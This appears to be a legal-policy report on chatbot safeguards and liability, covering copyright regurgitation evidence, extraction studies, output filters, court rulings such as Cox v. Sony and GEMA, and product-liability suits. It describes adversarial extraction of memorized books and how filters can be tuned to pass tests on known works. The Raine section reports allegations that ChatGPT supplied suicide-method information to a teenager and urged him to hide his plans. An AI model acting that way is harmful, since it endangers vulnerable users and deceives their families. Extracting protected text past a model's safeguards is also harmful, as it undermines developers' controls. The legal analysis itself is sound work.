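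Both sides also ran deliberate tests. OpenAI's expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. Using adversarial prompts on 19 articles, he recovered an average of 2.3 percent of their text. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, some of them on models and settings that ChatGPT users can't reach. According to OpenAI, they extracted text from less than 2.6 percent of the works, and recovered an average of less than 4.4 percent of the text of those works.

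OpenAI presents these results as a failure on the publishers' part. But PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) reports that the Times alone is suing over about six million articles. A share close to 2.6 percent would be more than 150,000 of them. The percentages in the book case can also mislead. The longest continuous passage that the authors' expert obtained after 5.3 million prompts was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI describes this as 0.62 percent of the book, but it is about six printed pages.

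### The plaintiffs' reply

The publishers mainly respond that nobody should rely on the 20 million conversations. In their July 2026 motion for sanctions, The New York Times and the other publishers say that OpenAI replaced about 10 percent of the conversations selected for the sample. OpenAI had deleted some of the originals and blamed a processing error for 731,402 other substitutions. The publishers say the changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web articles, and that redactions of their names and web domains made the rest harder to search. The sample also covers only consumer ChatGPT, not business customers or software built on OpenAI's models.

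The substitutions alone probably can't explain the low count. If the missing tenth had contained reproductions at ten times the rate of the rest, the overall rate would have risen from 1.2 to about 2.3 per million. The shortage of web-search conversations is a better objection, because a count dominated by other conversations is weak evidence about copying from fetched articles.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample and to treat "substantial and systematic" regurgitation as established. PPC Land reports that in their summary judgment motion they press their output claims only against Microsoft, because they consider the claims against OpenAI premature until the court decides on sanctions. They may therefore not have fully responded to the count of 24 yet.

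They also obtained older logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in March to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against regurgitation. PPC Land says the experts' opening reports drew 68 alleged regurgitations of news articles from 108 million conversations, which matches the total of these logs and the original 20 million. The combined rate is about 0.6 per million. If the older logs had contained far more copying, the total should have been higher, so the filter is probably not the main reason for the low counts, although the experts' search methods may have differed.

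There is less public evidence about books. Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) asserts that OpenAI's models reproduce the plaintiffs' books to users, but the supporting passage is almost entirely redacted. The brief quotes an OpenAI presentation which said that the training objective made its "models want to regurgitate" their training text. That supports the claim that the models memorize, but it isn't evidence of what users received. OpenAI says the plaintiffs have admitted that ChatGPT doesn't provide even excerpts of their books.

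### How both results can be true

The rate of reproduction in ordinary use depends on how many conversations could elicit memorized text and how often the safeguards then fail. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a request for a memorized article, and the safeguards fail in 12 percent of those. That would produce 1.2 reproductions per million conversations. The rate would be the same if ten times as many conversations contained such a request and the safeguards failed a tenth as often. OpenAI's figure can't be used to tell these cases apart, although the safeguards are ten times better in the second.

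During the earlier dispute over the logs, OpenAI (2025) told the court that the publishers' expert had expected 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the sampled outputs to contain relevant information, or about 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations. The 24 verbatim reproductions would be 2 to 12 percent of those. This estimate is rough, because the expert made the prediction before receiving the sample and "relevant" covers more than requests for an article's text. It is still a better measure of how the safeguards perform when tested than the share of all 20 million conversations, 0.00012 percent, since most of them had nothing to do with the publishers' work.

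In extraction studies, researchers request the text themselves, so the results don't depend on how often users ask for it. A successful extraction proves that the model memorized the text and that the safeguards can fail. It doesn't show that any customer received the text or would try to get it. The log counts are better evidence of how much copying reached consumers, but they provide little evidence of what remains in the weights. Which evidence matters depends on which kind of failure the legal rule counts. A publisher claiming lost readers needs evidence like the logs, while one claiming that the model itself is an unlawful copy needs evidence like the extractions.

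### Limits of the tests

The models are old for this field. The book authors' case covers seven models, from GPT-3, released in 2020, to GPT-4o mini, released in 2024. None of the three extraction studies tested a model released in 2026, so their percentages shouldn't be read as measurements of current products. Newer models could do better or worse, because memorization tends to increase with a model's size but developers also revise their safeguards. OpenAI says it kept improving its refusal training through 2023 and 2024.

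The choice of works matters just as much. Ahmed and colleagues mostly picked books that they had reason to think models had memorized well, and Liu and colleagues included prizewinners and bestsellers. Such books appear in many copies and quotations online, so a result for Harry Potter may not apply to an obscure novel. OpenAI's random selection of articles avoids this problem, but an average over thousands of obscure articles can hide a few that the model has memorized almost word for word.

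The results also depend on how "verbatim" is defined. If a model changes one word in ten, most long exact matches are broken up, though a reader would hardly notice. Near-verbatim recall allows for such small changes. OpenAI's expert included near-verbatim matches in the book count, but OpenAI describes the 24 news matches only as verbatim, so they might not include a lightly altered article. A five-word threshold has the opposite problem because it counts ordinary phrases as matches. None of these measures is the legal test for infringement.

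Hidden filters make the results even harder to interpret. OpenAI says that it checks ChatGPT's output with a Bloom filter, a compact index for quickly testing whether a sequence of words is on a list. Checking against the entire training set would be impractical, so the list contains only sequences that proved prone to regurgitation in OpenAI's internal tests. An outsider who fails to extract a passage can't tell whether the model never memorized it or the filter blocked it. Output filters lowered some of Gemini's scores in the retraining study.

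A developer could also add a plaintiff's works to its list after being sued. Its system would then do well in tests on those works while continuing to reproduce other people's. The Times's brief describes what OpenAI did with its filter after the lawsuits began, but that passage is redacted in the public version. To learn how well a filter protects authors in general, a court would have to test it on works that the developer didn't know about in advance.

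### A safeguard with a mathematical guarantee

Testing can show that a safeguard failed, but it can't prove that the safeguard will hold next time. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method with a provable limit. It runs a "safe" model, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, alongside a more capable "risky" model, trained on a wider mix that may include copyrighted works. At each step, the method blends their predictions for the next token, staying as close to the risky model as it can without moving too far from the safe one.

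The developer sets a total budget, K, for how far a response may depart from the safe model. Each token uses some of it, and the rest carries over to later tokens. If the prompt looks like the opening of a memorized book, the response starts with part of the budget already used.

For any prompt, and any response up to a chosen maximum length, He and colleagues prove that

D(blend ‖ safe) ≤ K

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. To calculate it, one takes each response the blended system might give, works out how many times likelier it is than under the safe model alone, and averages the logarithms of those ratios, weighted by how often the blend would give each response. If K is zero, the system behaves exactly like the safe model. A larger K lets it follow the risky model further, possibly into a memorized passage.

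The guarantee doesn't rule out copying or cap the number of copied words. Because D is an average, it can be low even if a rare response copies a great deal. The guarantee also depends on the safe model's training data. If somebody wrongly labeled a copyrighted novel as openly licensed, the system could reproduce it without exceeding the budget. The limit also applies to each response separately, and a determined user can ask for many.

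Like an output filter, the method leaves memorized text in the risky model's weights. It needs access to the model's token probabilities, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the method.

In tests on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels, across six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75 percent of the gap in copying between the risky model and the safe one. For example, if the risky model had a copying score of 40 and the safe model had a score of 4, closing 75 percent of the gap would lower the score to 13. Pairing Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model with a much smaller safe model took about 1.1 times the usual computation. A developer could reduce copying further by choosing a smaller budget, but the output would then read more like the weaker model's.

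## When do safeguards fail to decide a copyright case?

A good output filter helps a developer argue fair use, but some copyright claims depend on other facts. When a user is the infringer, US courts now consider what the developer intended, so a developer with a weak filter may not be liable. When the developer itself makes the infringing copy, a filter that blocks 999,999 infringing outputs in a million doesn't excuse the one it misses. And if the model's weights are themselves a copy of a book, the infringement happened before any filter ran.

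### From the Betamax to *Cox v. Sony*

The US Copyright Act doesn't say when one person is liable for another's infringement, so judges worked out the rules. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), film studios sued Sony because some buyers would use its Betamax, an early home video recorder, to infringe. Buyers could also record a program to watch it later, which the Supreme Court considered lawful. The Court held that selling the recorder to the public was not contributory infringement, because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Sony didn't have to build in anything to stop the infringing uses.

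*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned file-sharing software that also had lawful uses. The Court held that a jury could still find the distributors liable because there was evidence that they had encouraged infringement. They had advertised to users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service, they earned more when people used the software more, and they had declined to develop filters. A missing filter could strengthen other evidence of a bad purpose, but the Court said in a footnote that failing to prevent infringement couldn't make a company liable by itself.

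Lower courts applied a broader rule that allowed liability when a company knew of infringing activity and materially contributed to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Under that rule, a filter that let some infringing output through could expose a developer to liability. Once a publisher had sent the developer examples of a chatbot reproducing its articles, the developer knew about the problem, and a court might have treated the decision to keep running the chatbot unchanged as a material contribution.

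The Supreme Court rejected the broader rule on March 25, 2026, in a case about Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. This time Sony's music business was among the plaintiffs. Over roughly two years, a contractor for the music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices of apparent infringement on its customers' connections. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, which it said ended 98 percent of the infringement identified. The plaintiffs pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

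In *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion holds that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider either induced infringement through specific acts of encouragement or tailored the service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and taking "insufficient action to prevent it" is not enough to make a provider contributorily liable.

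That phrase describes a developer that learns of a leak in its filter and doesn't fix it. A general chatbot has many lawful uses, so a copyright owner can't show that it was tailored to infringement, and knowing about a leak isn't the same as encouraging infringement. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, also concludes that the majority seemingly rejected the old combination of knowledge and material contribution as a basis for liability. The Congressional Research Service expects similar disputes when users generate infringing content with AI tools, and thinks copyright owners will find them harder to win.

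Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected that the new rule makes the safe harbor for internet providers pointless. She argued that a provider with no realistic risk of liability has no reason to cut off repeat infringers, as the safe harbor requires. Thomas answered that the safe harbor only creates a defense, and that under the statute, failing to qualify for it doesn't count against a provider. Congress could change this, but for now a developer gains little protection from contributory claims by improving an average filter.

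### What could still show intent

*Cox* doesn't protect a developer that advertises infringement. If a company told customers that its chatbot would give them the text of paywalled articles, the advertisement would be evidence of inducement however well the filter worked. The case would be harder if a company weakened its filter because users were leaving for a rival that quoted song lyrics. The copyright owner would say the company had deliberately encouraged infringement, and the company would say it was reducing unnecessary refusals. Internal messages about why it made the change could then be important evidence.

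Messages that show only indifference probably won't be enough to prove intent. The music companies had statements from Cox employees who were frustrated with the notices and unwilling to lose subscription revenue by acting on them. Thomas mentioned these statements and still found no intent. He also counted Cox's warnings, suspensions and terminations in its favor, as evidence that it had discouraged infringement. Having no safeguard therefore does a developer little harm, but even a mediocre one helps it deny intent.

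A refusal to filter, like the one in *Grokster*, may still have some value as evidence. Thomas's account of that case covers the companies' marketing and business model but omits their refusal to filter, which Sotomayor's account includes. Still, the majority didn't overrule *Grokster*, so a plaintiff who already has advertisements like the ones in that case can presumably also point to a missing filter.

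Sotomayor would also have allowed claims for aiding and abetting. In her view, courts can sometimes infer intent from knowledge, as when someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it. The knowledge has to be specific. A developer that knows an account is extracting novels every day and keeps serving it is closer to her example than one that knows only that a few conversations in every million go wrong. Only two justices took this view, and both thought Cox lacked the necessary intent.

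A copyright owner could also claim vicarious liability, which *Cox* left unchanged. It applies when a company profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if it knows nothing of the particular infringement. The appeals court had found Cox not vicariously liable because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online, and the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling. A chatbot developer has much more control over its service than Cox had, and its filters help to prove that control, so the dispute would probably be about profit. A flat subscription resembles Cox's fee, but many business customers pay by the token and so pay more for longer outputs. That gives a copyright owner a somewhat better argument, though the developer can reply that it charges the same for lawful text.

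### Does the user or the developer make the copy?

Contributory and vicarious claims both require someone else to have infringed. Copyright owners would rather prove that the developer infringed directly, because direct infringement doesn't require intent or knowledge. After *Cox*, it matters a great deal who makes the copy. A careless developer may escape liability if the user makes it, while even a careful developer may be liable for copies it makes itself.

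Anthropic argues in the lyrics case that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer. Its best support comes from US decisions requiring volitional conduct, which means a direct infringer must do something to cause the copying beyond owning the machine. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a cable company let customers record programs on its central computers. The Second Circuit held that the customer who ordered a recording made the copy, much like someone using a photocopier in a shop. A chatbot also responds automatically to what a user types. In the OpenAI cases, Judge Stein has to follow *Cartoon Network*.

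The comparison to a photocopier is imperfect because the customer supplies the book. In *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a company streaming broadcast television was itself performing the programs, even though subscribers started each stream. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, but even he distinguished a copy shop from a video-on-demand service, which also responds automatically but chooses what to offer. An AI developer falls between the two because it chooses the training data but not which passages the model memorizes.

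Liability could reasonably depend on the prompt. The researchers who sent GPT-4.1 more than five thousand garbled instructions had clearly decided to copy *Harry Potter*. A parent who asks for a birthday song and receives a protected lyric hasn't decided to copy anything, and it would be odd to treat the parent, rather than the developer, as the copier. A rule that treated these cases differently would make safeguards relevant again, because a developer could avoid most of its own liability by blocking copying that users didn't ask for. It would also require evidence about each prompt, which is expensive in a case about thousands of works.

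In a case brought by GEMA, the Munich Regional Court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT had produced in response to simple prompts.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, may soon consider a more detailed test. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news websites, sued Google over answers from its Gemini chatbot, which retrieves web articles while preparing a reply. On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, gave his opinion on the case. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers the chatbot's provider responsible for infringing uses of an article if such uses are inherent in the provider's business model, or if the provider hasn't taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and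 effectively.

In the second situation, the outcome depends on whether the safeguard is adequate. Insufficient action can make the provider liable for the infringing answers under Szpunar's test, whereas under *Cox* it can't establish contributory liability by itself.

EU law gives press publishers a right in how they express a story but no monopoly on the facts, so some answers about the news would not infringe. Szpunar would ask whether Gemini got the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall, and whether its answer reuses the article's expression so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original. To infringe the separate right of making an article available to the public, Gemini would generally have to reuse recognizable expression systematically, so one leaked paragraph would matter less than a pattern. A filter that blocks only exact quotations might not be effective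 enough, because a close paraphrase can keep recognizable expression.

His opinion doesn't bind the Court, which began its deliberations afterwards. If the judges adopt his test, later cases will have to settle what counts as credible and effective.

### When the weights are the copy

In the GEMA cases, the Munich court also considered what the models themselves contained. It held in the case against OpenAI that lyrics memorized in the weights were copies, which no output filter can remove. That ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

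The same court went further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno. Suno's US-based service generates songs from short descriptions and has around two million paying subscribers, according to Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists four infringements involving six sample compositions:

- copying the songs in the United States to train the model;
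- reproducing them in Germany, because the model had memorized them;
- offering the model to the public;
- reproducing the songs in outputs and communicating them to the public.

An output filter addresses only the last of these. Suno could have blocked every recognizable song and still lost on the other three.

The court compared the model to an MP3 or a JPEG, file formats that discard some detail but still hold a recognizable song or picture. The comparison fairly answers the argument that weights are only numbers, since an MP3 is only numbers too. But unlike an MP3, a model may produce a memorized song only for certain prompts and only some of the time. The comparison is therefore much stronger for a song that comes out on a simple request than for one that takes thousands of attempts.

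The judges also applied American law to the training that took place in the United States, and explained fair use over 30 pages. They ruled against Suno after finding that it had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to obtain the songs. American courts don't have to follow their reading of fair use. The Freelance reports that Suno must withdraw the songs and tell GEMA what it has earned, and that the court will then set damages. As of September 7, 2026, Suno could still appeal.

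### The *Getty* case in London

The High Court in London reached a different result on November 4, 2025, in Getty Images' suit against Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, a picture agency, first made claims about both training and outputs but dropped them late in the trial. By then it accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. CMS's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* attributes Getty's decision to drop them to weak evidence and problems of jurisdiction.

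Some accounts, though not CMS's summary, say that Stability had blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples. If the block helped remove a claim from the case, it did so without any ruling on whether it was good enough. It would have worked only on services that Stability ran, because anyone could download Stable Diffusion and use it elsewhere.

That left a claim for secondary infringement, which in UK law means importing or dealing in an article that the defendant knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an AI model could in principle be such an article. But the claim failed because Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

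The Munich and British courts heard different cases, although they disagree in tone and The Freelance describes the Munich court as directly contradicting the British ruling. GEMA argued that the models had memorized particular songs and won on that point. According to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. It argued instead that the weights were an infringing copy because making them would have infringed if Stability had done so in the UK. A British court that hears good extraction evidence about a language model could therefore side with GEMA without rejecting what Smith found about Stable Diffusion.

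The IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that Smith gave Getty permission to appeal. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) previewed the hearing at the Court of Appeal. A central issue is whether an infringing copy has to contain a copy of the work. If Getty wins on that issue, a developer could be liable for bringing a model into the UK even if the model had memorized nothing. Removing duplicates from the training data or adding filters wouldn't help such a developer, who would need licenses or a model trained on other material.

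### How easily must the work come out?

US courts haven't yet decided whether a model's weights can be a copy of a memorized work. Chhabria, in the Meta case, and another California judge have rejected a different claim, that a model is an infringing adaptation of everything in its training data. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain that if the weights were a copy, creating or downloading the model would be direct infringement. A company that put Meta's Llama 3 on its own server would make a new copy of every book the model contained, even if no employee ever prompted it for text from those books. Fair use might still excuse the copying. US courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, and removing one novel from a model's weights is harder than deleting a file.

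Lemley is a law professor who has represented AI companies, including the defendants in Bartz and Kadrey. He and Cooper, who co-wrote the *Harry Potter* study, accept that a model encodes the text that people extract from it. But courts have never had to decide whether information that might or might not produce a work is a copy of it, and Lemley and Cooper find little help in the statute or earlier cases. They predict that under the current statute, courts will most likely take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract it in a straightforward way. They find this outcome unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law.

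On this approach, whether a model contains a copy varies with the book and the model. A model could contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of an obscure novel from the same training data. Extracting *Harry Potter* was straightforward with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, but not with GPT-4.1.

Safeguards might still matter if courts test the product as users encounter it. Extracting text from GPT-4.1 was difficult partly because the model refused, so a developer could use refusal training and filters to keep the weights from counting as a copy. If courts test the weights alone, filters outside the model don't matter. Testing the weights fits the legal issue better, because blocking access to a copy doesn't remove it. Testing the product would mean that the same weights were a copy on one company's website but not on another's. It would also make little sense for a model that anyone can download,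 since the person who downloads it doesn't have to run the developer's filter.

### The EU exception for text and data mining

EU law has no general fair use defense. Developers rely instead on an exception for text and data mining in Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive. Text and data mining means automated analysis of text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. The exception covers only works that the developer has lawful access to and whose copyright owners have not opted out, and the developer may keep its copies only for as long as the mining requires. None of these conditions concerns what a model later outputs.

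Verfassungsblog (2025) noted that lawyers have disagreed over whether the exception covers generative AI at all. In its OpenAI ruling, the Munich court held that it doesn't cover memorized lyrics, because a copy that remains in the model isn't there for analysis. A developer that follows this ruling has to prevent memorization during training, since controlling outputs afterwards doesn't remove the copy from the model.

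Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, is more favorable to developers. He advises the Court not to answer the Hungarian court's questions about training, because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because training isn't an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publisher's right covers. He discusses training anyway and concludes that the exception generally permits it, but warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional.

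The Court's press release doesn't describe his reading of the exception as depending on output controls. Those controls are a factor in his test for whether Google is responsible for Gemini's answers. On that approach, whether the exception covers a developer's training wouldn't depend on how well its filter worked, and even a strong filter wouldn't excuse training on works the developer had obtained unlawfully, as the Munich court found Suno had done.

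Output controls could still matter under the three-step test, which limits copyright exceptions to special cases that don't conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. A model that reproduces whole novels competes with sales of them, so a publisher could argue that the exception shouldn't cover the model's training. Szpunar concluded that the test didn't call for a narrower reading of the exception. The argument for excluding training would be stronger with proof of regurgitation, which this case lacks. According to Courthouse News reporter Hong, a judge at the hearing pressed Google's lawyer on memorization. The lawyer acknowledged that statistical systems can't completely rule it out, but said there was no evidence of Gemini reproducing specific articles.

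If the judges accept Szpunar's advice, they will leave the training questions undecided for now. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) notes that Hungarian courts have already sent the Court two more cases on generative AI and copyright.

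## When does US law treat a weak safeguard as a product defect?

Since October 2024, families have been suing chatbot developers over suicides and other deaths. Most argue that the product was dangerous because its safeguards were weak, missing or switched off. They rely on negligence and product liability, which are mainly state law, so the rules vary by state. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, an article written for AI companies, courts have not adopted a general theory of duty or defect for these systems. As of early December 2026, no US court was known to have found, after weighing the evidence, that weak safeguards made a chatbot defective.

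### Negligence and the cost of a safeguard

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. A plaintiff has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and caused an injury as a result. Leaving out a safeguard is negligent only if a reasonable company would have included it.

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known version of this test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by its size (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if

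B < P × L

Most safeguards reduce a risk without removing it, so P here has to be the reduction that the safeguard achieves.

Suppose a $50 million harm has a 10 percent chance of happening in any year, so the expected loss is $5 million a year. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year and cuts the chance to 4 percent reduces the expected loss by $3 million, so omitting it looks unreasonable. If it cuts the chance only to 8 percent, it reduces the expected loss by $1 million, and a reasonable company could leave it out. The break-even point is 6 percent. Two experts who put the remaining risk at 5 and 7 percent would therefore disagree about whether the company was negligent, even if they agreed on everything else.

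The cost of a safeguard should include what other users lose. If the safeguard also ends so many harmless conversations that users lose $1.5 million worth of service, its total cost is $3.5 million, and even the stronger version then costs more than the harm it prevents. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody can put a dollar value on a death with much confidence, but lawyers on both sides argue about the same quantities.

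The figures also matter for causation. A safeguard that cuts the chance of harm from 10 percent to 4 percent prevents six of every ten harms, so someone harmed without it can say it would probably have prevented the injury. The weaker version prevents only two in ten. If it cost just $500,000, omitting it would be negligent, but a plaintiff with no other evidence could still lose, because it probably wouldn't have prevented her injury. In practice, a court would look closely at what happened to her.

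### Design defects and missing warnings

Product liability claims usually allege a manufacturing flaw, a defective design or an inadequate warning, as Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* explains. Chatbot plaintiffs focus on design and warnings because the company built the product as it intended. Even under strict liability, they have to show that the design was defective.

Courts use two main tests to decide whether a weak safeguard is a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. A plaintiff might argue, for example, that no parent expects a homework helper to discuss suicide methods with a child. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm at acceptable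 cost. Juries weigh cost against risk much as they do in negligence cases, but they judge the product rather than the company's conduct.

California, where most of the ChatGPT cases are pending, lets plaintiffs use either test. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), its supreme court held that once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states require the plaintiff to prove that a better design was available. The California rule greatly helps chatbot plaintiffs, because the developer holds most of the test results.

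The consumer-expectations test may be harder to use. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited it to products that jurors can judge from everyday experience. OpenAI could argue that few people have a settled idea of how safe a language model should be. But hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, and jurors probably know more about it than about how a car's wheel assembly behaves in a crash, the issue in *Soule*.

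A developer can be liable for failing to warn about a weak safeguard even if it didn't know how to build a better one. In California, a manufacturer has to warn about dangers it knew of, or could have known of given the scientific knowledge of the time. For example, a developer may not know how to fix a safeguard that works less well in long conversations, but it can tell parents about the problem. The plaintiff also has to show that a warning would have made a difference, which is hard if few people would have read it.

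### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The most important ruling so far came from a federal court in Florida, where Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had become attached to a character on Character.AI, Character Technologies' app for chatting with invented personalities. Google had licensed the developer's technology and hired some of its key engineers.

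On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She found the app to be a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The alleged defects included missing safeguards, such as checks on users' ages and ways to report problems. Conway reasoned that Sewell's harmful conversations were possible only because of these defects.

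Conway also held that Character Technologies owed a duty of care, because it had released an app that created a foreseeable risk the company could control. The failure-to-warn claim went ahead because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

The court kept Google in the case as an alleged maker of a component part. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* (2025) explains that Garcia alleged Google contributed technology to the app's development. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman worries that this reasoning could make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for what other companies build with it. He thinks suppliers might respond by keeping their models to themselves. His worry is somewhat overstated, because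 Garcia alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app, beyond supplying software.

Because Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, she didn't decide whether the safeguards were inadequate, whether better ones would have saved Sewell, or what Google knew. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal the ruling early, and the parties later settled. Other judges may find the order persuasive but don't have to follow it.

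### Is a chatbot a product or a service?

Strict product liability applies to products, but courts have usually treated software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its California filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The EU's new Product Liability Directive largely settles the question there by including software, but American judges still have to decide it case by case.

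McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) trace many of the terms in the AI cases to earlier suits over social media, where the rulings conflict. In 2023, a California state judge dismissed a negligent design claim against Meta after concluding that Facebook was more like a service than a product. That year, a federal judge in California examined individual features instead of classifying whole platforms. Conway's approach is closer to the federal judge's and favors plaintiffs who can name a specific missing control.

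In California, a plaintiff may not need to prove early in a case that an app is a product. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, McLaughlin (2023) allowed a strict liability claim over the Uber app to proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that the app was a product, and left the evidence for later. But a trial judge's ruling of this kind isn't precedent.

A ruling for OpenAI on this issue would end the strict liability claims but probably not the whole litigation, although National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that it would be dispositive. Service providers must also take reasonable care. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features. If ChatGPT is a service, its users can still sue for negligence, but they lose the advantages of strict liability, including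 the California rule that makes the manufacturer justify its design.

### The First Amendment and Section 230

In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that users have a First Amendment right to receive what a chatbot writes. Conway let the company assert its users' rights but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center. The issue matters because the First Amendment has often blocked lawsuits that blamed a song, film or video game for someone's death.

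AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticize this part of the ruling, as does Goldman, who replies that stringing words together is what speech is. The critics have the better argument, because people still have an interest in reading a paragraph about history when software wrote it, and a government that could freely ban chatbot answers would have great power over what people read.

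But a finding that the output is speech wouldn't protect every design choice. Conway's distinction works reasonably well for an age check or a parental control, because neither determines what the chatbot may write. It works badly for an output filter, because a claim that the developer should have blocked certain sentences is a complaint about their content. Plaintiffs' claims are therefore less vulnerable to a constitutional challenge when they concern safeguards that do less to stop the dangerous text itself.

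Goldman rejects the distinction altogether. He argues that design is part of a developer's expression and that nobody can explain what is wrong with an app without discussing its content. He also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require them online. That last argument soon became weaker when the Supreme Court, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. The decision doesn't settle whether a state can require them for a general chatbot.

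Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a victim usually can't sue a social network over another user's post. But a chatbot writes its own replies, and the statute counts a company as a provider of any information it is responsible for creating even "in part." OpenAI would therefore have trouble attributing ChatGPT's answers entirely to its users or to the people who wrote its training data. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* rates a Section 230 defense as highly unlikely to succeed. The defense would be stronger if a chatbot merely passed on a web page it had retrieved.

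### What the Raines allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), they allege that the chatbot became their son's closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and urged him to keep his plans from his family. They plead negligence and failure to warn. They also plead that the product's design was defective under both of California's tests for design defects.

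Much of the complaint concerns a safeguard that detected danger but did not act on it. The Raines say that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but never ended a conversation, told his parents or passed the case to a person. They say it also scored his last photograph, sent hours before he died, at 0 percent for self-harm risk, although ChatGPT had months of conversations with him as context.

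A jury should find it easier to fault OpenAI for ignoring the flags than for missing the photograph, because OpenAI had already paid for the detector. But acting on the flags would also interrupt some users wrongly. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If an automatic stop wrongly interrupted 0.2 percent of them, it would affect 1.4 million people a week, some in distress and looking for someone to talk to. OpenAI could reduce that number by acting only after several high-confidence flags. On the Raines' figures, that rule would still have triggered a stop in Adam's case.

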